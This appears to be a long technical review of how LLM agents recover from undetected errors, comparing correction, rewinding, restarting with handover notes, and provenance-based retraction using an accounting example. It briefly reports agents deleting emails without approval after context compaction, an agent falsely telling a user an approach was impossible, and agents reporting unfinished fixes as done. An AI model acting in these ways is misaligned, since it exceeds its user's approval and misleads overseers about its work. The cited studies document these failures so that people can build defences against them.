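V\* is the success rate under the best possible choices. Suppose the accounts agent would succeed 60% of the time after a restart, 80% of the time after a rewind to step 11, and 10% of the time after a rewind to step 30. The best choice gives 80%, which beats always restarting, consistent with the theorem. But in practice a language model makes the choice, and if it picks step 30, the success rate is 10%, so having more options helps only if the model chooses well among them. Yu and colleagues describe the result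 as "a capacity statement rather than a performance guarantee".

In some of their own tests, a narrower method beat RIR. On GAIA, with Qwen3.8-27B, Reflexion got 52.6% of the tasks right and RIR got 50.7%. Reflexion always restarts after a failure and carries over a written reflection. It could use more steps in total than RIR, which may explain the difference.

### Rewinding, reflecting, or both

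Yu and colleagues tested which parts of RIR mattered by switching them off one at a time on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. "Reflection only" updates the memory but never restores a checkpoint. "Rollback only" restores checkpoints but doesn't show the memory to the agent. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions and has no recovery method. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

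| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.4 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Reflection only | 34.0 | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Rollback only | 35.4 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Both (RIR) | 36.7 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| Both, reviews at fixed intervals | 36.9 | 69.0 | 76.4 |

Combining reflection and rollback worked better than using either alone with all three models. With DeepSeek-V3, the combination completed 17 more tasks than reflection alone and 20 more than rollback alone.

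The last row weakens this result. It keeps both parts and changes only the timing of the scheduled reviews, yet with DeepSeek-V3 nearly all the advantage disappears. Either timing matters as much as the combination does, or differences of several points are partly chance. The results average three runs, but without a measure of how much the runs differed, it is hard to tell which.

The choice of checkpoint also mattered. With Qwen3.8-27B, picking a checkpoint in a single pass gave a success rate of 72.0% and always restarting gave 71.6%, both below the 75.6% for reflection without rewinding. On this model, a poorly chosen rewind was therefore worse than none. With Qwen3-14B, both methods did slightly better than not rewinding.

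### When rewinding did worse than carrying on

An earlier method shows more clearly that rewinding can backfire. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, in which one model acts and a second checks its actions. When the second model finds a mistake, the harness resets the environment, replays the earlier actions, and lets the first model continue with the second's feedback. Past mistakes stay in the prompt as a warning.

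Li and colleagues tested GA-Rollback with three small models on ALFWorld, WebShop and the Game of 24. It always improved on an agent that acts without writing out its reasoning. But adding it to ReAct lowered the success rate in five of the six tests on ALFWorld and WebShop. With Qwen2.5-14B, for example, success on ALFWorld fell from 89.6% to 83.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the checker's reasoning sometimes conflicted with the agent's own. They also say that GA-Rollback has trouble identifying which step to go back to on longer tasks.

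Yu and colleagues later compared GA-Rollback with plain ReAct, using three models on three benchmarks. GA-Rollback did worse in seven of the nine combinations. The largest gap was on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3, where GA-Rollback completed 62.7% of the tasks and ReAct completed 85.8%.

Rewinding can't explain all of that gap. GA-Rollback made only 22 rewinds per 100 tasks there, so even if every rewind had caused a different task to fail, the loss would have been smaller than the 23 points observed. Part of the gap may arise because GA-Rollback's acting model, unlike ReAct's, doesn't reason before each action. The tests in which Li and colleagues added GA-Rollback to ReAct are therefore better evidence that rewinding itself can hurt performance.

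GA-Rollback also handles long-hidden errors poorly because it limits how far back a single rewind can go. Yu and colleagues set the limit to 4 steps. From step 60, the accounts agent could return only to step 56, where its summary would still contain the wrong revenue.

### What to carry across a rewind

The evidence on whether to delete failed attempts from the context seems to conflict. Contextual drag is a reason to delete them, but AgentRewind completed far fewer tasks when it did so without keeping a note.

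These findings are compatible because a failed attempt contains both wrong steps that a model can copy and information that it may need. The tests of contextual drag mostly used maths problems and similar questions, which already contain most of what the model needs, so removing the attempt loses little useful information. But an agent often learns things that it can find out only by acting.

In one of Yu and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, an agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It searched three cabinets, found a spray bottle, and put that on the toilet instead. RIR took the agent back to before it picked up the spray bottle but kept a list of what was in the cabinets. The agent then skipped the two cabinets it had finished searching, went to the countertop and found the soap bottle. Without the list, it might have searched the cabinets again. If the harness had kept the list but not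 restored the room, the spray bottle would still have been on the toilet.

AgentRewind's ablation comes closest to a direct comparison: with the files restored each time, the agent did best with only the note in its context, less well with the failed steps as well as the note, and worst with neither. For the accounts agent, the options look like this:

| Carried across | What the agent reads after step 11 | Main risk |
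|---|---|---|
| The raw attempt | Steps 12 to 31 in full, with a warning that they contain an error | Copying the wrong conversion |
| A lesson with its conditions | "An earlier attempt read the rate as euros per dollar. This month's document gives dollars per euro, so divide. The results of the 40 supplier checks are attached and still valid." | The lesson itself may be wrong |
| Nothing | No further text | Repeating the checks, and perhaps the misreading |

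The lesson is usually the best choice, and RIR's instructions for writing one are sensible. The model must give the conditions under which each cause of failure occurred, because if the lesson only says "X does not work", the model will treat X as ruled out everywhere on the next attempt. It must not claim that something is impossible or doesn't exist just because it failed to find it. It must also describe past results as history, as in "an earlier attempt posted revenue".

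The raw record of the attempt can stay in storage for audits even when the agent no longer reads it. The restored context also needs to include records of outside effects that still stand, such as the letter to the bank.

### When the lesson is wrong

A lesson can be correct for one case but too broad for others. Suppose the accounts agent writes "always divide dollar amounts by the exchange rate". This works until a document gives the rate in euros per dollar, when the agent will make the opposite error and divide instead of multiplying. "Don't trust the rate document" would be a worse lesson, because the document was right.

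Yu and colleagues describe a run in which a wrong lesson remained after a correct rewind. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in ALFWorld, where it can hold only one object at a time. It first picked up a hand towel, so every later attempt to pick up something else, including the cloth it needed, failed with the message "Nothing happens". The model inferred that the cloth could not be picked up and stored this in the environment model.

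The first rewinds went back to points where the agent was already holding the towel, so they changed nothing. The fourth went back to the right checkpoint, the start, when the agent's hand was empty. But the stored lesson still discouraged the agent from taking the cloth, and it picked up the towel again and got stuck in the same way. By the end of the run, after nine rewinds and 100 steps, the model had recorded four times that the cloth could not be picked up.

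Asking for conditions didn't prevent this. The lessons included a condition, that an object must be "interactable", but it was the wrong one. The useful lesson would have been that the agent could not take the cloth while holding the towel.

Other lessons are plausible but too vague to help. In a ScienceWorld run, the agent had to make red paper using a recipe that called for mixing paper with red paint. When it failed to pick up the paper, the model wrote as its lesson that it needed the correct name or method. The agent then tried to look at or pick up the paper 39 times under two different names. It read the recipe 13 times and rewound 14 times, but never tried to mix anything.

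A rewind can also succeed despite a wrong diagnosis. In another ScienceWorld run, an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in a different room, and the model attributed the failure to the wording of the command. The rewind happened to put the agent back in the room with the battery, where the same command worked.

These runs show why a lesson shouldn't be permanent, but not how often lessons go wrong, because Yu and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular problems and gave the agents extra steps. If the harness stores each lesson with the steps it came from, a reviewer who later finds that the agent was holding a towel can see which lessons to withdraw.

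## Starting again with a fresh context

A restart keeps none of the agent's history, unlike a rewind, which keeps the part from before the error. The harness opens a new context window with the original task and access to the environment, and often adds a handover note, a short account of the earlier work. The old transcript can stay in storage, but the new agent doesn't read it.

The main advantage of a fresh context over rewinding is that nobody has to find the root error first. But a new context window doesn't remove errors stored outside it. In the accounts example, the working notes and long-term memory still contain false items, and the new agent could read both within its first few steps.

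### Why coding tools recommend it

Roo Code tells users to treat a session as disposable once wrong information has entered it. A corrective prompt may suppress the errors for a while, but the wrong information stays in the history, and the model is likely to use it again when the conversation moves beyond what the prompt covered. IBM's help page for its coding assistant Bob gives much the same advice. Starting a new task in Bob clears the old messages but keeps the rules and project files on disk.

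Neither company supports this advice with measurements, and it is probably too broad. In the control runs by Dokme and colleagues, most repairs survived even though the wrong steps remained in the history.

### Do agents do better without the failed history?

In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, had a weak model attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over from those runs and completed 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start. Some of this gap may come from the choice of tasks, since the recovery test included only tasks the weak model had failed.

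Letta also varied what the new model received. Models did best from a clean start, worse when they inherited only the altered environment, worse still with a summary of the failed actions, and worst with the full list of actions. This supports keeping the failed actions out of the new context, but also shows that a fresh context can't make up for a damaged environment.

*ContinuityBench* tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on runs that the experimenters interrupted partway through. Interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. In 11 of 18 settings, a structured summary alone worked better than the same kind of summary plus the full history. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence for leaving the history out.

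Another experiment favoured keeping the history. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a second agent take over the same files. The table shows the results when both agents used the same Qwen model. An event in the table is one action by the agent or one tool result.

| What the new agent received besides the files | Median events | Tasks solved |
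|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 46.4% |
| Full transcript | 41 | 52.5% |
| Free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Structured note | 55 | 50.8% |

An agent without any account of the earlier work needed about twice as many events, because it had to work out what its predecessor had changed and tested. For this model, the notes' small effect on the share of tasks solved could have been due to chance, but the notes consistently reduced effort for all three models that took over.

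The results probably disagree because the histories differed in quality. Letta's transcripts all came from failed runs, whereas KC and Budathoki's agents had only been stopped, and at 61 of the 181 points the task was already solved. KC and Budathoki also told the new agent to treat the handover as historical evidence and check it. The accounts agent's history contains one misreading, a few results that depend on it, and 40 sound supplier checks, so a restart with a good note suits it better than a restart with nothing.

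Restarting may discard good work that a rewind would keep. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave an agent new attempts at desktop tasks it had failed, with the same number of attempts from each starting point. Attempts from an earlier step succeeded more often than attempts from the beginning, even when the researchers picked the step at random. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. The researchers restored each state for the agent, so the result shows what a perfect rewind could achieve.

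### When to give up on a run

A restart gives up whatever chance the current run still had. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out what this means for automatic restarts. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and a monitor flags 90% of the failing runs but also 10% of the successful ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p in the time that remains, restarting every flagged run changes the overall success rate by

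0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05.

Restarting gains 35 percentage points when p = 0.8. When too little time remains, p = 0 and restarting loses 5 percentage points, even though the monitor is just as accurate.

Their data on coding tasks show how much p can vary. They estimated that restarting after 16 of the 30 allowed model calls raised success by about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually finished early, and lowered it by 42 points for a DeepSeek model that often needed more than 16 calls.

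Jain and Vedam also tried clearing the conversation while keeping the agent's edits to the files. On four hard tasks, the agent succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with this method, compared with 1 of 20 without it, and the method cost 57% more. The tasks were too hard for the comparison to show much about success rates. Still, clearing only the conversation leaves any wrong edits in the files.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang et al., 2026) compared giving a coding agent a fresh start with letting it continue. The researchers resumed the agent many times from different steps of 47 failed runs and looked for the earliest step at which a fresh start was more likely to succeed than continuing. They found such a step in 30 runs and made 240 real restarts with the remaining budget. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The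 gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose steps where continuing had looked poor.

Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting from the first step a judge model flagged as a mistake would lower success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest judges also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A flag from a judge model is therefore a weak reason to abandon a run. The accounts reviewer has a much better reason, because a figure is known to be wrong.

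### What summaries leave out

The handover note is the weakest part of a restart. If the misled agent writes it, the note will contain the agent's false beliefs. By step 60, the accounts agent is working from a compacted summary, so it would copy revenue of €1,250,000 into the note without the calculation that could expose the error. A note based on long-term memory could also bring back the rule to multiply by 1.25.

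Summaries also lose instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when given a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating that instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

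They then placed 15 such instructions in long conversations and compacted them. On average, the methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions, but results varied widely. Two simple methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none, while GPT-5.4 mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation. Most of the other models were small, and many of the conversations were made by joining separate sessions. But on 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

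Stronger models in real use seem to do better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. The losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |

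An agent can often recover what it should build from its files, but an instruction such as "don't file the return until I have approved it" may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues also ran a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and the tenth was missing about two. The loss depended heavily on the model, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7.

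Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any standing instruction into a separate list. The harness then attaches this list to every summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions. For a restart, the harness can do the same with the user's original messages, which are still in the stored session history.

A summary can also change how certain something seems. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that had settled on a way to do exactly what its user wanted. Its context was compacted before it had built anything, and it then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

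Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three methods. Their method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as an ordinary summary. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. This is a single case, but their explanation is plausible. They suggest that the agent had to infer its earlier decision from whatever the compacted text retained. The ordinary summary had headings for goals, progress and decisions, but none for how well established each claim was.

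The source of a claim is also easy to lose. In *Compaction Laundering* (2026), claims from tool output mostly survived five consecutive compactions, but the summaries rarely recorded where they came from. An agent's own report of success does not replace a source. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), four of ten code fixes that agents had reported as done failed when checked.

### Rewriting the handover note

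If the accounts agent wrote its own note at step 60, it might read:

> We are closing the company's accounts in euros. All invoices are in. We converted the dollar invoices at 1.25 and posted revenue of €1,250,000 and tax of €250,000. We have checked all 40 suppliers. The next step is to file the tax return.

The figures are wrong, and "posted" is no longer true because the reviewer has restored the ledger. The rate has no units, so the new agent can't tell that the conversion was done in the wrong direction. The correct supplier checks look as reliable as the false revenue figures.

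A better note separates what someone has verified from what the old agent merely believed:

| Status | Entry | Source or action |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Close the company's accounts in euros | The user's first message, copied word for word |
| Verified | Dollar invoices total $1,000,000 | Invoice list |
| Verified | The rate is 1.25 dollars per euro | Rate document |
| Verified | Tax is 20% of revenue | Tax rules |
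| Verified | The ledger contains no revenue or tax entry | Ledger, read after the restore |
| Verified | The 40 suppliers' bank details are correct | Saved tool output, up to step 31 |
| Unverified | No invoices are missing | The old agent's summary gives no source, so check before posting |
| Known error | An earlier session read the rate as euros per dollar | Don't reuse its revenue or tax figures |
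| Known error | A saved memory says to multiply dollar invoices by 1.25 | Ignore it |
| Past effect | The ledger showed wrong figures from step 15 to step 60 | Tell anyone who used them |

This note leaves out the correct revenue on purpose. A message that corrects an agent in place should supply it, because the old calculation is still in the context. The new agent has no wrong calculation to copy, so it can work out the revenue from the sources, and the reviewer can check whether it gets €800,000.

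The reviewer or the harness should write the verified entries from documents and stored tool output. In a coding example from *FC-SWE* (2026), a program assembles the note in a fixed order: first that the last attempt failed and the files are clean again, then the error messages and failed tests, and finally the old solution, which the new agent may keep, revise or discard. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, the list of changed files and the latest test command also come straight from the logs.

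An agent can repeat an action even when the handover note is accurate. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), 2 of 114 continuations repeated an update that the handover recorded as complete. This is rare, but in a ledger it would create a double entry, so the harness should check for an existing entry before posting a new one.

*Do Not Restart* (2026) argues that a new agent should finish only the remaining work, without undoing or duplicating the previous agent's work. This is sensible after an ordinary interruption, but after an undetected error some of the finished work is wrong, so the new agent needs to know which parts to redo.

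### Choosing between correction, rewind and restart

The three methods differ in how much text they remove and in what has to be true for them to work:

| | Correction | Rewind | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes | Nothing | Everything after the chosen step | The whole transcript |
| Keeps | All the work and all the errors | The early history, plus a note | The task and the environment, plus a note |
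| Main cost | Possible relapse into the error | Finding the error and repeating later steps | Repeating most steps and rediscovering context |
| Assumes | The agent updates everything that depended on the error | A checkpoint exists from before the error | The note, saved memory and environment are free of the error |

A rough calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose closing the accounts takes 80 steps, so 20 remain at step 60. A correction takes 25 steps, including 5 to redo the affected work. A rewind to step 11 takes 69, and a restart takes all 80. If one attempt takes c steps and succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is c/p. The success rates here are invented:

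| Method | Steps per attempt | Chance of success | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 25 | 25% | 100 |
| Rewind | 69 | 75% | 92 |
| Restart | 80 | 80% | 100 |

Rewinding is expected to take the fewest steps, but only by a small margin. If corrections succeed half the time, their expected total falls to 50 steps and they become the best choice by far. Correcting becomes better than rewinding once its success rate passes 25/92, or just over 27%, so a small change in the estimate reverses the decision. If the supplier checks took 11 steps and a good note carries over their results, the expected total falls to about 77 steps for a rewind and about 86 for a restart.

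The formula assumes that someone notices every failed attempt, which is doubtful when errors can go undetected. If nobody notices a failure, there is no second attempt, and the failure does damage equivalent to D steps of work. The expected total is then c + (1 − p)D steps. With the success rates in the table, this total is lowest for correction when D is below 88 steps, for rewinding between 88 and 220, and for restarting above 220. A wrong tax return could easily do more damage than that, which favours restarting because it is the most likely to succeed, even though it is the slowest method.

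The formula also assumes that every attempt starts from the same state. Rewinds and restarts come close to this if they also restore the environment. But a failed correction leaves more wrong text in the context, so the next correction may have less than a 25% chance of working.

Finally, attempts have to be independent, but data on repeated attempts suggest they are not. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent whose chance of success drops after a failed attempt stays in its context. One coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, which fits only an 11% chance of success on each later attempt. Yang attributes the drop to the contaminated context.

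But Yang also gives figures for an agent that started afresh on each attempt. It solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas it would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts had been independent. Applying Yang's formula to these figures gives a chance of success of about 7% on each later attempt. This is also a steep drop from 33.2%, but the agent had no failed history to cause it. The simpler explanation is that some tasks are too hard for the agent, however often it tries. If the rate document is confusing, a new agent may misread it as the old one did, and the note's line about the direction of the rate may then help more than the fresh context.

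## Tracing what an error influenced

Selective retraction is an alternative to correcting, rewinding or restarting the agent. It withdraws the root error and everything that depends on it, and keeps the rest. In the accounts example, this requires knowing which items depend on the misread exchange rate.

### Provenance, taint and justification

- **Provenance** is a record of what an item came from and what the agent derived it from. For the tax provision, it would show that the agent calculated €250,000 at step 20 from the revenue and the 20% tax rate.
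- **Taint** is a mark placed on a suspect item and passed to everything that the item may have influenced.
- A **justification** is a set of items that together are enough for a belief to stand.

Taint and justifications can give different results because taint tracks influence and justifications record support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. A document can also support a conclusion that the agent reached without reading it. A reviewer can use taint to find the items to check, then use justifications to decide which can stay.

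### Truth maintenance

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle introduced the truth maintenance system, a component that records why a reasoning program holds each of its beliefs. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) briefly describes Doyle's system.

Every belief is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed) and has a list of justifications. A simple justification names some beliefs that must be in and, optionally, some that must be out. A belief is in if at least one of its justifications holds. Requiring some beliefs to be out allows for defaults, such as "a supplier's bank details are correct unless the supplier has reported a change".

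When the program withdraws a belief, the system relabels whatever relied on it. A dependent stays "in" if it has another valid justification; otherwise, the system labels it "out" and repeats the process for its dependents.

Beliefs can't justify each other in a circle. Suppose the accounts agent posts revenue to the ledger from its summary and later confirms the summary against the ledger. The two figures seem to support each other, although both come from the misread rate. Doyle's system requires a chain of support that starts outside the circle, so when it retracts the rate, it retracts both figures too.

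"Out" means only that the program has no reason to believe something, not that it is false. The program keeps the justifications of beliefs that are out, so if the reviewer was wrong about the rate, it can restore the old figures without recalculating them.

A truth maintenance system treats each statement as a plain symbol, so the reasoning program has to detect that the agent misread the rate and work out the correct revenue.

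### The accounts example as a graph

The table lists the agent's beliefs with their justifications. It includes the conclusion that the company needs an audit because its revenue is above €700,000.

| Belief | Justification | After retracting the misread rate |
|---|---|---|
| The dollar invoices total $1,000,000 | Invoice list | In |
| The rate is 1.25 euros per dollar | The agent's reading at step 12 | Out |
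| Revenue is €1,250,000 | Rate and invoice total | Out |
| Tax is 20% of revenue | Tax rules | In |
| The tax provision is €250,000 | Revenue and tax rate | Out |
| The company needs an audit | Revenue and audit threshold | Out |
| The 40 suppliers' bank details are correct | Suppliers' records | In |
| Multiply dollar invoices by 1.25 (saved memory) | Rate | Out |

The retraction follows the links from the rate to the revenue, and from there to the tax provision and the audit conclusion. It doesn't reach the supplier checks, even though the agent did them later, because no link leads to them from the rate. Once the agent reads the rate correctly and calculates revenue of €800,000, the audit conclusion is reinstated with a new justification.

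The summary from step 35 is harder to handle because it mixes sound and unsound items. If the graph treats it as a single item that rests on everything it reports, the whole summary goes out and the agent loses sight of the supplier checks. The solution is to split it into lines with separate justifications:

| Line in the summary | Rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Converted dollar invoices at 1.25 | Rate | Withdraw |
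| Revenue is €1,250,000 | Revenue at step 15 | Withdraw |
| Tax is €250,000 | Tax provision at step 20 | Withdraw |
| Checked 40 suppliers' bank details | Supplier checks up to step 31 | Keep |

Ordinary compaction doesn't record these links, so a reviewer would have to rebuild them by matching each line to a step in the stored session history. This is manageable for four lines but not for a summary of several pages.

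### A second source for the tax provision

For this example only, suppose the company also owes €90,000 in tax from an earlier year. Its tax adviser worked from the original invoices and wrote that the company should set aside €160,000 + €90,000 = €250,000. The agent reached the same figure using the wrong rate, so its provision is right by accident.

The provision now has two justifications, the agent's calculation and the adviser's letter. When the reviewer retracts the rate, the calculation fails but the letter still supports the provision, so it stays. Taint tracking, however, still marks the figure because the agent calculated it from the rate, and a clean second source doesn't remove the mark.

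Justification keeps more sound work here, but only if the second source is independent. If the adviser had copied the revenue from the ledger between steps 15 and 60, the letter would also depend on the misread rate. The harness does not record what happens in the adviser's office, so its graph would still show two separate sources. Taint is safer in that case because it puts the provision on the list of items to check.

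De Kleer's own system makes shared origins easier to see. It labels each belief with the sets of basic assumptions that are enough to derive it. Let r be the agent's reading of the rate, i the invoice list, x the tax rules and a the adviser's letter. The labels are then:

- Revenue of €1,250,000: {r, i}
- Tax provision of €250,000: {r, i, x} or {a}

Without r, a belief still holds if the remaining assumptions, {i, x, a}, contain at least one of its sets. The provision holds because they contain {a}, but the revenue doesn't because its set, {r, i}, includes r. The system doesn't have to relabel any belief as "in" or "out", and de Kleer presents this as a way to avoid retraction altogether.

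De Kleer's system helps a reviewer who isn't yet sure what went wrong. Doyle's system can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. When two assumptions contradict each other, de Kleer's system records the contradiction and keeps the consequences of both, so the reviewer could compare what follows if the agent misread the document with what follows if the document is wrong. The drawback is that n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and an agent makes a new assumption whenever it reads something.

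### How much to give up

Philosophers and logicians have studied the same problem under the name belief revision. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its principle of minimal change requires a person to give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

One of the theory's conditions for withdrawing a belief, called Recovery, is controversial. Let K be a set of beliefs, K ÷ p what remains after the removal of p, and + the addition of a belief together with its logical consequences. Recovery then requires that

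K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p,

so removing p and adding it back restores every original belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then confirms that she did have a child. That is no reason to believe in the son and the daughter again. In the same way, if the accounts agent learns from a sound source that revenue is above €700,000, the old figure of €1,250,000 shouldn't return.

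A variant of the theory that suits agents better stores only beliefs that stand on their own, and discards any merely derived belief that loses its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show that two people with the same beliefs may have to revise them differently. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe believes each of these separately, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't. Two agents' notes could likewise contain the same sentences and need different retractions, so deciding what to retract requires knowing the provenance of each belief as well as its text.

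### Why strict taint marks everything

A language model can draw on its whole context when it produces each token, so an error anywhere in that context could have influenced any later reply. Errors are easier to trace in a spreadsheet, where each formula specifies the cells it uses.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that carries labels through an agent's work. They built it to stop malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, but the same labels can carry the names of sources. If A, B or C may have written one text, and B, C or D another, a text that combines the two gets the label {A, B, C, D}. The labels travel as follows:

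- A model's reply gets the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in its prompt.
- A tool call gets the label of the reply that requested it.
- A tool's result gets the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

If the misreading at step 12 has a label, every later reply gets the same label, and so do the 40 supplier checks, because the agent requested them while the misreading was in its context. Even a second, correct reading of the rate document would get the label. Costa and colleagues describe the rule for replies as sound but possibly "overly conservative", and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive.

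In the accounts example, strict taint therefore marks exactly the steps that a rewind to step 11 would remove. Its only advantage over a rewind is that it also marks copies of the error in summaries, notes and long-term memory.

FIDES limits the spread by hiding some tool results from the agent. It stores each hidden result in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name, which the agent can pass to other tools. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the hidden content, and its answer goes into another variable. In the accounts case, the separate model could read the rate document, and a calculator tool could then use the stored rate. The main agent would never have the rate in context, so the supplier checks wouldn't get the rate's label. With the security checks switched off, the extra complexity lowered performance on a benchmark of agent tasks by 6.3%.

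This is harder to apply to honest mistakes. FIDES can mark a web page as untrusted as soon as it arrives, but nobody suspects the rate at step 12, so the harness would have to label every source by name and let the reviewer search for one of those names at step 60. The harness also couldn't hide every source, because the agent has to read some of them to decide what to do next.

Labels can help keep the parts of a summary separable, depending on whether a model or a program writes it. If a model writes the summary, every line gets every label, but a program that copies saved results into a list can keep a separate label for each line, much as FIDES can label each field of a tool result.

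Even strict labels miss an error's influence on what the agent chose not to do. Suppose the agent decides that the company is too large for a tax relief because of the inflated revenue, and never applies for it. There is no application to label, so a search for labeled items won't find the mistake.

### Four ways to narrow it down

A harness can use more specific evidence to work out which steps really used the rate, but each method makes its own errors:

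| Method | What it can miss | What it can overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Record what each step reads and writes | Influence from text that was already in the context | Items that a step read but didn't need |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | Sources that it used without citing them | Sources that it cites but didn't use |
| Have a second model find the links | Items that reappear in different words | Coincidental matches |
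| Rerun the step without the suspect item | Influence through other copies of the item | Random differences between runs |

Recorded reads are the most reliable because the harness writes them itself and anyone can check them against the log. But if a step opens a file with 50 figures and uses one, the record links the step to all 50.

Wang and colleagues rate the model's own citations as the weakest evidence in their survey. A model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Its written reasoning has the same weakness, because that is also just text the model produced. The accounts agent could accurately cite the invoice list for its revenue figure but leave out the exchange rate.

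A second model can find links that nobody recorded, and DeFA, the method described earlier for locating root errors, became less accurate without such links. But the second model is making judgements, which can be wrong. It might connect the misread rate to an interest rate of 1.25%, or overlook the saved memory because it doesn't mention a currency.

The harness comes closest to testing whether a step depended on a suspect item by deleting the item from the context, rerunning the step and comparing the results. The test can miss the dependence when copies of the item remain. If the harness deletes only step 12 and reruns the tax calculation, the model still finds revenue of €1,250,000 at step 15 and calculates €250,000 again, so the tax provision looks independent of the rate. Models also vary from run to run, so one changed answer doesn't prove dependence, and repeating all 48 steps after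 the error several times would take more computation than a rewind.

In a related method that Costa and colleagues describe, Siddiqui and colleagues identify the messages that influenced a reply and regenerate the reply from those messages alone. This avoids the need to prove independence, because the new reply can't have drawn on anything that was left out. It is also about as useful as the original. For the accounts agent, the harness could write a new summary of the supplier checks from the stored tool results, leaving the rate and anything that depends on it out of the prompt.

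The methods work best together. Records of what was read can limit what needs checking, a second model can suggest which links are real, and reruns can be reserved for work that would take a lot of effort to repeat.

### REVISE

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded reads to redo only the work that a change affects. The system is for workflows of separate steps with known connections, where each step calls a model or a tool. It handles changes that arrive while the workflow is running, such as a user's correction.

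The workflow keeps its data in structured fields, and the harness gives each step a read-only view that records every field the step uses. A record might show that a step read only `plan.budget`. The record also shows whether the field supplied data or decided which step ran next, so REVISE can catch some of the influence on the agent's choices that data labels miss. If a step goes through a whole list, the system records that the step depends on the list's membership, so a later addition or deletion counts as a change.

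When a correction arrives, REVISE compares the old and new data, finds the steps that read a changed field, and follows the connections to later steps. It then assigns each step one of five actions. Suppose the accounts ran as such a workflow and the reviewer corrected the rate while the tax return and some of the supplier checks were still in progress:

| Action | Applies to | In the accounts |
|---|---|---|
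| Cancel | Affected steps that are running | Drafting the tax return |
| Avoid | Affected steps that haven't started | Filing the old return |
| Recompute | Affected steps that the new version still needs | Revenue, tax provision and the return |
| Continue | Unaffected steps that are running | The remaining supplier checks |
| Reuse | Unaffected steps that have finished | The completed supplier checks |

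A step could still read outdated data after this plan is made. REVISE therefore checks every result again just before it becomes final and holds back the step's outside effects until the result passes.

How much REVISE redoes depends on how complete the records are. If they are complete, it redoes only the affected steps. If it can identify only the earliest point of conflict, it redoes everything after that point. For the accounts, this would repeat the supplier checks, as a rewind does. If it can't find a safe point, it restarts the whole workflow.

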